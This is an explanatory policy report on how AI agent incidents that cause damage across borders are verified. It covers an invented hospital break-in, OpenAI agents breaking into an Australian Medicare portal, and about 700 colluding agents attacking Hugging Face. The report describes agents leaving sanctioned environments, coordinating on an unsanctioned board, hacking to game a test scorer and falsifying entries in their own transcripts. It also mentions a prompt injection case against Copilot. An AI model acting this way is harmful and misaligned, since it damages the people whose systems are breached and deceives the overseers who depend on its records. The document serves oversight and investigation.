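# Verifying AI agent incidents and damage across borders

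## What must be established when an AI agent causes damage abroad

Verifying an AI agent incident means establishing, from evidence that outsiders can check, what an AI agent did, who was running it and what harm followed. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that lets the model use tools such as a browser or a command line. Because agents work over the internet, they can act on computers in other countries. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, went beyond their intended boundaries and entered outside systems without permission, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. An invented case, simpler than any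 of the real ones, is enough to show what an investigator needs to know.

### An invented case

A company in state A builds a model and runs an agent on it, using servers rented from a cloud firm in state B. The company instructs the agent to find security flaws in a set of practice programs and to stay inside the practice network. One night the agent gets out to the internet, finds a working password for a hospital in state C, logs in to the hospital's appointment system and copies some files. Four hours later the appointment system fails, and the hospital spends the next day turning patients away.

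The company is the developer because it built the model, and in this case it was also running the agent. State A is the home state, where the developer is based and whose law most directly binds it. State C is the affected state, where the intrusion and the damage occurred. State B hosts the servers, and its law governs what the cloud firm may hand over. Experts who met in London in December 2025 considered the same pattern, with harm in one country, a model from another and infrastructure in a third, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*.

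In this report, an incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm or broke the limits set for it. If the hospital's system had refused the password, the event would still have been an incident, but only a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not. Official definitions differ. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces the OECD definitions, under which an "AI incident" has to lead to harm and an event that could plausibly do so is an "AI hazard". The EU AI Act also requires harm for nearly all of its "serious incidents", as *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out, whereas the public AI Incident Database accepts near-harms and unproven allegations. Investigators in state C therefore cannot assume that a developer had to report a failed break-in to anyone.

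### Who holds the evidence

The hospital's own logs list logins, opened files and changes to the system. From these, its staff can tell that a login at 2:10 a.m. used a valid password and came from an internet address belonging to a cloud firm in state B, but not whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent made it.

The developer has the transcript, the stored record of the agent's run, including its actions and any written reasoning the developer kept. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe what a full record would contain: the prompts, the outside material the agent took in, its reasoning, its actions, the inputs and outputs of each software component, and the timestamps and version identifiers that tie these together. But the transcript shows only the replies that the hospital's computers sent to the agent, not what happened on the wards.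 Gomez and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of incident reporting. A developer may see the triggering event but not the harm, because the harm occurs outside its systems.

Cloud and network firms hold the records that connect the hospital's log to the developer's transcript. The cloud firm can match an internet address to a particular machine and a paying customer at a given minute, which the hospital cannot do from the address alone. Network operators may have the times, endpoints and volume of traffic, but seldom its content, since most traffic is encrypted.

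The evidence is split among companies, and some of it may be deleted before anyone looks for it. The Future Society reports that confidentiality terms in contracts typically stop companies along the AI supply chain from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly claim that the harm began elsewhere. In the invented case, three legal systems also apply. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems set a minimum of six months, but the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may run out before anyone recognises an attack built up in small steps.

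### The six questions

An investigator has to establish that the event occurred, which agent did it, who was running it, why it happened, how much damage followed and whether the developer has fixed the fault.

**That the event occurred.** The hospital's log is the natural place to start, but a hospital with poor logs may notice only a crash. Sometimes only the developer knows what happened. California's civil complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but made only 27 of those cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report that cites NBC News. If the allegation is right, an affected state may depend on the developer to learn that there was an incident at all. Once both sides have produced records, the investigator has to put them on one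 timeline, which is difficult because computer clocks often differ. Suppose the developer's log records the agent's last command at 06:08 and the hospital's log records the system failure at 06:10. If the clocks differ by five minutes, the failure may have come first.

**Which agent did it.** Technical attribution means establishing which agent, model and developer an action came from. In this case, investigators must trace the internet address to the cloud firm, then to the customer's account and rented machine, and finally to one run of one agent on one version of a model. The developer may have had hundreds of agents running that night, and an agent can start other agents and hand work to them. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a record of the identity and permissions behind each use of a tool. Only the developer can establish the final links, but the cloud firm can confirm that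 the developer has identified the right machine. The match would be strong if the hospital's log and the transcript showed the same commands in the same order and at the same intervals.

**Who was running it.** In the invented case, the developer was running the agent. If the developer had instead sold the use of its agent to a shipping firm whose employee set the task, the evidence would again be split between the firm, which would know what its employee asked for, and the developer, which would know how the model behaved. How much freedom the agent had on the night also matters, and this may differ from what its designers intended. Pustozerova and colleagues contrast a person who presses "approve" on an agent's code with a user who lets the agent act continuously without review. These facts do not settle legal attribution, which is the question of which person, company or state is answerable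 in law. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written for Just Security by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state.

**Why it happened.** Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and the hospital case could involve any of them. A system factor would be a flaw in the software that should have confined the agent. A contextual factor would be a web page where an attacker had planted instructions for agents to follow (prompt injection). A cognitive error would be the agent mistaking the hospital's address for that of a practice machine. Ezell and colleagues use this term for observable mistakes, without assuming a human-like mind. The cause affects who is to blame, since planted instructions would mean an attacker was involved, and nobody has yet looked for one.

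The developer holds nearly all the evidence about what caused an incident. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether the assistant had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. They would have needed activity logs and the model's reasoning. A model's written reasoning is still imperfect evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the action. An investigator may therefore want to rerun the event, which requires the same model version, settings and surrounding software from the developer and, in the invented case, a working copy of the appointment system from the hospital.

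**How much damage followed.** The hospital can count the cancelled appointments and the cost of repairs, but it cannot trace the copied files, which went to a server in state B and perhaps further. The order of events does not prove that the agent caused the crash, because old hospital software also crashes on its own. The hospital might restore its appointment system within a day but be unable to make a copied medical record private again. Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in layers, asking whether someone has contained the event, regained control, restored the technical systems and restored the affected society. An investigator should not rely on the developer's estimate or the hospital's alone, since the developer benefits from a low figure and a hospital seeking compensation benefits from a high one.

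**Whether the fault has been fixed.** Changing the hospital's passwords protects only the hospital. The developer has to close the hole in the practice network, and the evidence that it has done so consists of change logs, test results and a list of the other places where the same agent is running. The affected state cannot see any of this from outside. One check is not enough, because the next version of the model may bring the fault back.

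### Checking a rule and checking an event

Much of the work on verifying international AI agreements concerns compliance with rules. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Suppose that states A and C agree that no developer may run security tests on agents that can reach the internet. Developers would declare their test sites, and inspectors would visit the sites and check them against the declarations. The parties could agree in advance which records everyone must keep, and inspectors who missed something could still find it months later.

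Anyone investigating what happened that night at the hospital has to work with whatever records survive. If the developer has deleted the transcript, a later visit cannot replace it. Chain of custody, the documented handling of evidence from collection to analysis, also matters more, because it shows that nobody swapped or altered the evidence. But the investigator has a date, a victim and a definite set of actions to explain, and need not search a whole industry for violations. A regime that is good at one of these jobs may be poor at the other, so proposals to copy an arms control body for AI incidents call for caution. Confirming that the problem has been fixed involves some of both jobs, since it starts from one event and ends in continuing checks.

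Either kind of checking becomes harder when the claim is that something did not happen. One authentic log entry may be enough to prove that an agent opened patient record 4,112. To support the claim that it opened no patient records, the investigator needs a log of every route to the records, grounds for believing that the log is complete, and some assurance that no second agent was at work. Harack and colleagues describe the same imbalance between states, where a government can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but would need a great deal of varied evidence to show that it has none.

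They also describe how inspectors start from what a state has declared, look separately for omissions and inconsistencies, and use any input whose total quantity they know, such as computing power. The more of that total the declared activities account for, the less is left for hidden ones. The same arithmetic applies to the hospital. If the cloud firm's records show 2 gigabytes of traffic from the hospital to the agent's machine, and the transcript accounts for 1.9, then 0.1 gigabytes remain unexplained. That limits what the agent could have taken by that route, but 0.1 gigabytes is enough for 50,000 text records of two kilobytes each, so the developer's denial would still be unproven. The method also depends on unaltered records, which is why later proposals use tamper-evident logs.

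### How sure an investigator must be

A standard of proof sets how sure an investigator or court must be before making a finding. United Nations inquiries commonly use "reasonable grounds to believe", which requires enough reliable information for a sensible person to conclude that the event took place. Civil courts in common-law countries usually use the balance of probabilities, which requires that a claim be more likely true than not. American courts apply "clear and convincing evidence" to some civil claims, such as fraud, and this standard requires that the claim be highly probable. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means that no sensible doubt remains.

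The answers to the six questions need not all meet the same standard of proof. Reasonable grounds would justify warning other hospitals about the agent on the first morning, while an order to pay for the damage would require stronger evidence. Gomez and colleagues apply this idea in their test for escalating incidents, which attaches a level of confidence to the finding that AI was a cause.

### Who should verify

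Supporters of an international inspectorate want states to create a standing body with the right to enter developers' premises and examine their records, as nuclear inspectors do at declared sites. Others would rely on national regulators, with the home state using its legal power over the developer and sharing its findings with the affected state. Some draw on aviation and favour independent accident investigators, who look for causes and leave blame to the courts. Still others want governments and companies to deal with each other directly, through official channels and voluntary disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an early example of such disclosure, OpenAI's agreement to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

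## How the incidents of 2026 were found and checked

In 2026, whoever had access to the evidence checked the incidents. An Australian agency compared OpenAI's account of a break-in with its own logs, four outside researchers worked from the public pages of a German wiki, and investigators from two research organisations spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The cases differ in who held the evidence and how much of the developer's account others could test.

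### The Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

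Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of the break-in from OpenAI 83 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and about another 29 to tell the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it is better to give notice with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister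 says it took ‘way too long’*). The delay also affected the evidence, because staff who went back to the agency's logs in September were looking for events three months old.

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. It said a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had opened patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a means of regaining access. It offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". The agency's staff first saw the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day, during a daily check of the inbox.

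The flaw in the portal was the easiest part to test. On 15 September the agency confirmed it with the help of penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission. The agency rated the impact as "low", told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security for the government, and took the portal offline that evening. But the test showed only that someone could have broken in as OpenAI described. To find out whether the agent had done exactly what the email described, the agency had to go through its own logs, which its staff were still doing on 18 September.

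That same day, officials wrote in a submission for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, that there was "currently no evidence" that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted patient-level records, personal information or credentials. This list closely matches the one in OpenAI's email. "Currently" was accurate because the log review was unfinished, but a busy reader could easily have mistaken OpenAI's claim for the agency's own finding. When Albanese made the breach public, he was similarly cautious, saying that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

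Even a finished log review might not have shown everything the agent read, because a web server normally logs the requests it receives but not necessarily every file that a program on the server then opens. If the Medicare server kept only ordinary logs, OpenAI's transcript would be the fullest record of what the agent read. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September to ask for more context, and the next day it helped to arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco for 22 September. Australia was relying on OpenAI's cooperation. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they had discretion over whether to notify.

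Services Australia was not a neutral checker either, because it ran the website with the flaw. Its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, wrote in a text message that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Both the agency and OpenAI had reasons to prefer a finding that the incident was small. The Australian AI Safety Institute had less to lose from a bad finding, but nobody had brought it in by 19 September, nine days after the email. Asked about this, McDonald replied that the first effort had gone into verification, mitigation and looking for signs of intrusion. For those nine days, the agency handled the matter as an ordinary software flaw.

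Public accounts also differ over what the agent reached. OpenAI's email concerned program files, settings and a test file. According to the timeline in Information Age, the agent retrieved public and non-public data, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes private files containing general Medicare data. These accounts may be compatible, since a settings file is also non-public data, but confirming this would require a list of the files. HeadTopics also counts three government sites that the agent accessed in June, while Information Age reports that OpenAI confirmed access to data within at least five federal and state sites. The smaller figure probably covers one agent's task, and the larger all of OpenAI's known Australian cases.

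### What the Australian review examined

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a "rapid review" of whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing arrangements were fit to deal with a cyber incident involving AI. The terms do not include testing OpenAI's account of the night. Services Australia and the Signals Directorate, which had both handled the incident, took part in the review.

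Albanese announced the outcome on 10 November. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the report, and he suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He called the direct implications of the breach minor. Without the report, outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind his assessment or OpenAI's.

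The third recommendation, on reporting, is the most relevant to future cases. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes it as advising the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Albanese went further, telling reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. A duty to report would shorten the second delay in the Medicare case, the month between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It would do less to shorten the first, because a company cannot report an incident it has not yet found.

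The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. In a criminal investigation, police could at least have tried to obtain the transcript through American authorities instead of depending on what OpenAI offered.

### The German wiki

Four outside researchers with no access to a developer's records used the public pages of DseWiki, a German wiki, to reconstruct what AI agents had done there. They counted 14,666 edits, attributed them to 3,103 agents and linked the agents to OpenAI.

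The count of edits is firmer than the count of agents. Wikis usually keep a dated history of every page, so anyone with the same pages can repeat the count of edits. Counting agents requires a rule for deciding which edits belong together. The researchers' total would be too high if one agent signed with two names, and too low if two agents shared a name. News reports of the same finding can also give figures that differ almost fivefold, depending on whether they lead with edits or agents, because the totals work out at about 4.7 edits per agent.

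The link to OpenAI is the hardest part to establish from outside. Names, timing and subject matter on public pages can point to a developer, and many edits that point to the same developer are better evidence than one. But someone else could imitate those features, so a firm technical attribution would need the developer's transcripts, as in the hospital example. Public pages also don't show why the agents were there or what instructions they had.

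Unlike the Australian agency, the researchers needed nobody's permission, and OpenAI could not choose which pages they read. But their method works only where agents leave public traces, and the Medicare portal's internal files were not public.

### The investigation inside OpenAI

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the victim of a much larger incident. It cut the intruders off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

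OpenAI then invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed outside examination of the three cases. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

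On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and the test's role. Six resemble questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on the test's role, which could favour the company because a badly built test would take some of the blame. The investigators concluded that the impossible tasks had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

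The investigators' scope did not include the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the repairs it planned. They therefore did not establish two of the six things an investigator has to establish, the amount of damage and whether the developer has fixed the fault. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, so they only partly explained the cause.

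OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The investigators could test this claim, and the transcripts and Hugging Face's statement supported it. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, but checking whether this was the first time was out of scope.

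### Objections to the terms, and the investigators' defence

A company can shape an inquiry without falsifying anything if it chooses the period, agrees the questions and controls publication. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved in the attack, which bears directly on why the incident happened. The investigators made further changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone.

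The investigators' main protection was a statement at the start of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text says so. This is better than an unmarked redaction because readers can see where information is missing and have the investigators' word on whether it matters. Readers still have to trust the investigators, since nobody outside the arrangement can compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

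METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at the usual price, to analyse the records. A greater threat to its independence was its need for future access. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also supports the concern about METR's independence. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider whether its findings might
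 jeopardise future invitations.

The investigators defend the arrangement by pointing to how much OpenAI gave them and how early. While the company's own inquiry was still under way, they received more than a thousand transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. They also questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. They had planned to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. A company intent on a flattering report could have stopped after the first visit. But the extra visits depended on OpenAI's permission, which another developer may not give.

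### How good the evidence was

The investigators' evidence improved considerably on their third visit. On the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection tends to contain the agents already under suspicion. On the third, they received an overlapping set of 1,196, which a simple search had identified as coming from agents that used the main message board. In all, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

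The investigators then tested whether their set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it. With a sample of 100, these estimates have a margin of error of a few percentage points. The test could detect missing agents, because their messages would have had no matching action in the transcripts. However, both sets of records came from OpenAI, and the investigators had no direct access to its systems. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way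 that mattered, but could not rule it out.

They also could not rerun the event to test their explanation, because OpenAI had taken the understandable safety measure of deactivating and encrypting the main model. This internal research system accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it.

Three people could not read all the text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, and some of their work was wrong. They missed a large amount of data for a draft chart in one case, and in another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project without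 making clear that the act was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was both a tool and a subject of the investigation, since about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on it. Wijk and colleagues say their method would not have been robust against a model that lied in its analysis. They noticed no specific case of this, but were not confident that they would have. They defend using AI on the grounds that the work would have been completely infeasible without it in the time they had, which is probably right given the amount of text. A second reading by another company's model would have been useful, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system process its transcripts.

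In at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent of those evaluated, the investigators found clear evidence that agents had falsified entries about their own actions. Every case they saw was a small and obvious test, and where the agents' reasoning gave a motive, it was to mislead the automatic scorer rather than a human reader. The 7 per cent is more likely too low than too high, because the automated search missed at least one known example and a skilful falsification would be harder to find. A transcript with one false entry may still contain thousands of accurate ones, so the figure does not measure how much of the evidence is worthless. But because agents can falsify entries, an investigator cannot treat a transcript as a neutral recording, even when the developer hands it over unaltered.

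The findings on how the agents behaved and coordinated are fairly strong because they draw on two large sets of records that the investigators compared. Much less is independently established about the consequences. The investigators did not measure the harm to Hugging Face, or to a customer of the cloud provider Modal whose rented computing space the agents had also entered. They did not examine whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. They also did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it was published, and confirming it was not part of their task.

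### How other cases came to light

Other incidents came to light in different ways. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its own runs, and Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. Google confirmed a case after a press inquiry. The table lists these with the three cases above.

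| Case | How it came to light | What that route depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI reviewed past runs and emailed the agency | The developer searching its records and choosing to give notice |
| DseWiki | Outside researchers studied public pages | Traces that anyone could read |
| Hugging Face | The victim disclosed an attack, and OpenAI then identified its agents | A victim able to detect the intrusion |
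| Anthropic's cases | Anthropic reviewed its own runs | The developer searching its records and choosing to disclose |
| UK AI Security Institute's case | The institute published an incident report | A public body willing to report on cyber testing |
| Google's case | Google confirmed it after a press inquiry | A journalist who already had something to ask about |

Six cases are too few to show which route finds the most incidents, and the table omits incidents that nobody found. Much of what is known appears to come from developers searching their own records. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. The company said it was still reviewing about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of material, and that the search was using around 7,000 specialised chips and costing more than $500,000 a day.

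Few affected states could repeat a search on that scale, even if OpenAI gave them the data. Affected states would also struggle to check a developer's report that it found nothing. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. That may well be true, but Australia does not have the Anthropic records it would need to check the claim.

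## The case for an international inspectorate, and what nuclear safeguards show

No Australian official had a right to enter OpenAI's offices or search Anthropic's records. Supporters of an international inspectorate believe that affected states are normally in this position. They most often name the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

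### The argument for an international body

A national regulator's powers mostly end at the border. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes an example. In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot built by the American company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. xAI then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. Grok was following its users' requests, unlike an agent that breaks into a hospital, but the limits on jurisdiction are the same in both cases. However, the affected state still has something to search if the developer has staff or servers there, even if the transcripts are elsewhere. French investigators, for example, raided the Paris offices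 of X, the social network on which Grok runs.

Many states also lack people who could investigate. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cites figures in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Australia could call on a signals intelligence agency and penetration testers, and it still needed OpenAI to explain what had happened. A poorer state might not even be able to read its own logs. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports a fairness argument from Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, that countries without major AI laboratories are putting AI into government services and critical infrastructure but have no say in how companies build or release it.

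The developer's home state could investigate for everyone, since it can compel the company to hand over records. But it may want its AI companies to succeed, and a rival state would have little reason to accept its findings. Inspectors from many countries could give both states the same facts. This is the best reason to make the body international, although the states that most need a neutral inspector are the least likely to let one in.

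### What governments and companies have proposed

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal signed by 22 leaders. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the names. The signatories represented 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. News reports mistakenly counted 22 states. By late November, Gill put the number at 32 states and the Commission. The United States and China, where most developers of the most advanced models are based, did not sign.

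The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, even if those models have harmed no one. The signatories did not ask for inspectors to visit a developer after a break-in, though an institution with a verification role could later do this.

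Stubb prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to leave its form open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN connection, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report relaying a Politico interview. Støre hopes that the G7 and G20, smaller groups of large economies, will take up the subject.

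Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards and asked states to "explore all options", including this one. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, a framework convention, such as the UN climate convention, is a treaty that sets out broad principles and institutions and leaves the details for later. Balakrishnan said AI might need an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the IAEA, which verifies compliance. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he also wanted a way to report serious incidents quickly across borders, and that he called a lack of trust between countries the main obstacle.

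Parliamentarians for Global Action has endorsed the proposal. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, which urges the UN General Assembly to pass a resolution starting negotiations. The signatures do not bind any government. According to Biometric Update, a convention would have to settle whether countries would recognise each other's evaluations, and whether the new body would have enforcement powers or leave enforcement to governments.

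Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar appeal in February 2026. At a summit in New Delhi he said that the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA for AI, able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed. His proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September were more limited: common standards, rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A developer can support all of these without accepting inspectors who arrive uninvited and choose which transcripts to read. Altman's support for an IAEA-like body matters because OpenAI would be among the first companies it inspected, but no one can judge how far that support goes until he says what right of entry he has in mind.

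At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. He co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had just published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident. The news agency dpa-AFX reported the brief's conclusion that nobody could be sure of keeping such agents under control as they became more capable and harder to monitor.

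The General Assembly created the panel to assess existing research, and the panel cannot demand a transcript or enter a company's premises. Its counts of agents and messages match those that Wijk and colleagues published in August, so the brief gave the findings wider authority but was not a second investigation. If OpenAI had refused to admit Wijk and colleagues, the panel would have had far less to assess.

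### Where the proposals stand at the UN

The United States has resisted any move towards an international authority. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has instead agreed with China on a direct channel for AI incidents.

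On 15 December 2026 the General Assembly is to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI. According to Biometric Update, the plenary will cover who sets the rules for identifying, securing and holding to account autonomous AI systems, and is meant to build political support before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. An informal plenary does not adopt resolutions, so it cannot create an inspectorate or open treaty negotiations.

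In December, the Assembly is also due to consider, at a formal plenary, a resolution drafted by Russia on the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. A committee approved it on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, whereas Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, a Russian report, gives 42. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for the text, even though it involves no inspections. Some states may have objected more to its sponsors, who included Belarus and North Korea, than to a UN role, but negotiators of a convention would still start from this division.

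At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants states to establish it by next year with independent oversight, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports. Gill said the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. It might help the hospital's government train investigators, but it would not give them access to the developer's offices.

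### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA uses declarations, measurements and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty does not require this of the five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), though they have offered some civilian sites for inspection. An AI inspectorate on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

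Safeguards begin with the state declaring to the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is and how each facility is designed. Operators measure the material and report to a national authority, which passes the figures to the IAEA. The agency therefore depends on a working national regulator in each country, and it deals legally with the state, not with the company that owns the plant.

Inspectors then check the figures by material accountancy, which resembles a stock audit. They divide a plant into areas and draw up a balance for each:

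material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then hold 90 kg. If inspectors find 88.5 kg, 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. To decide whether measurement error could explain the gap, they weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the operator's books.

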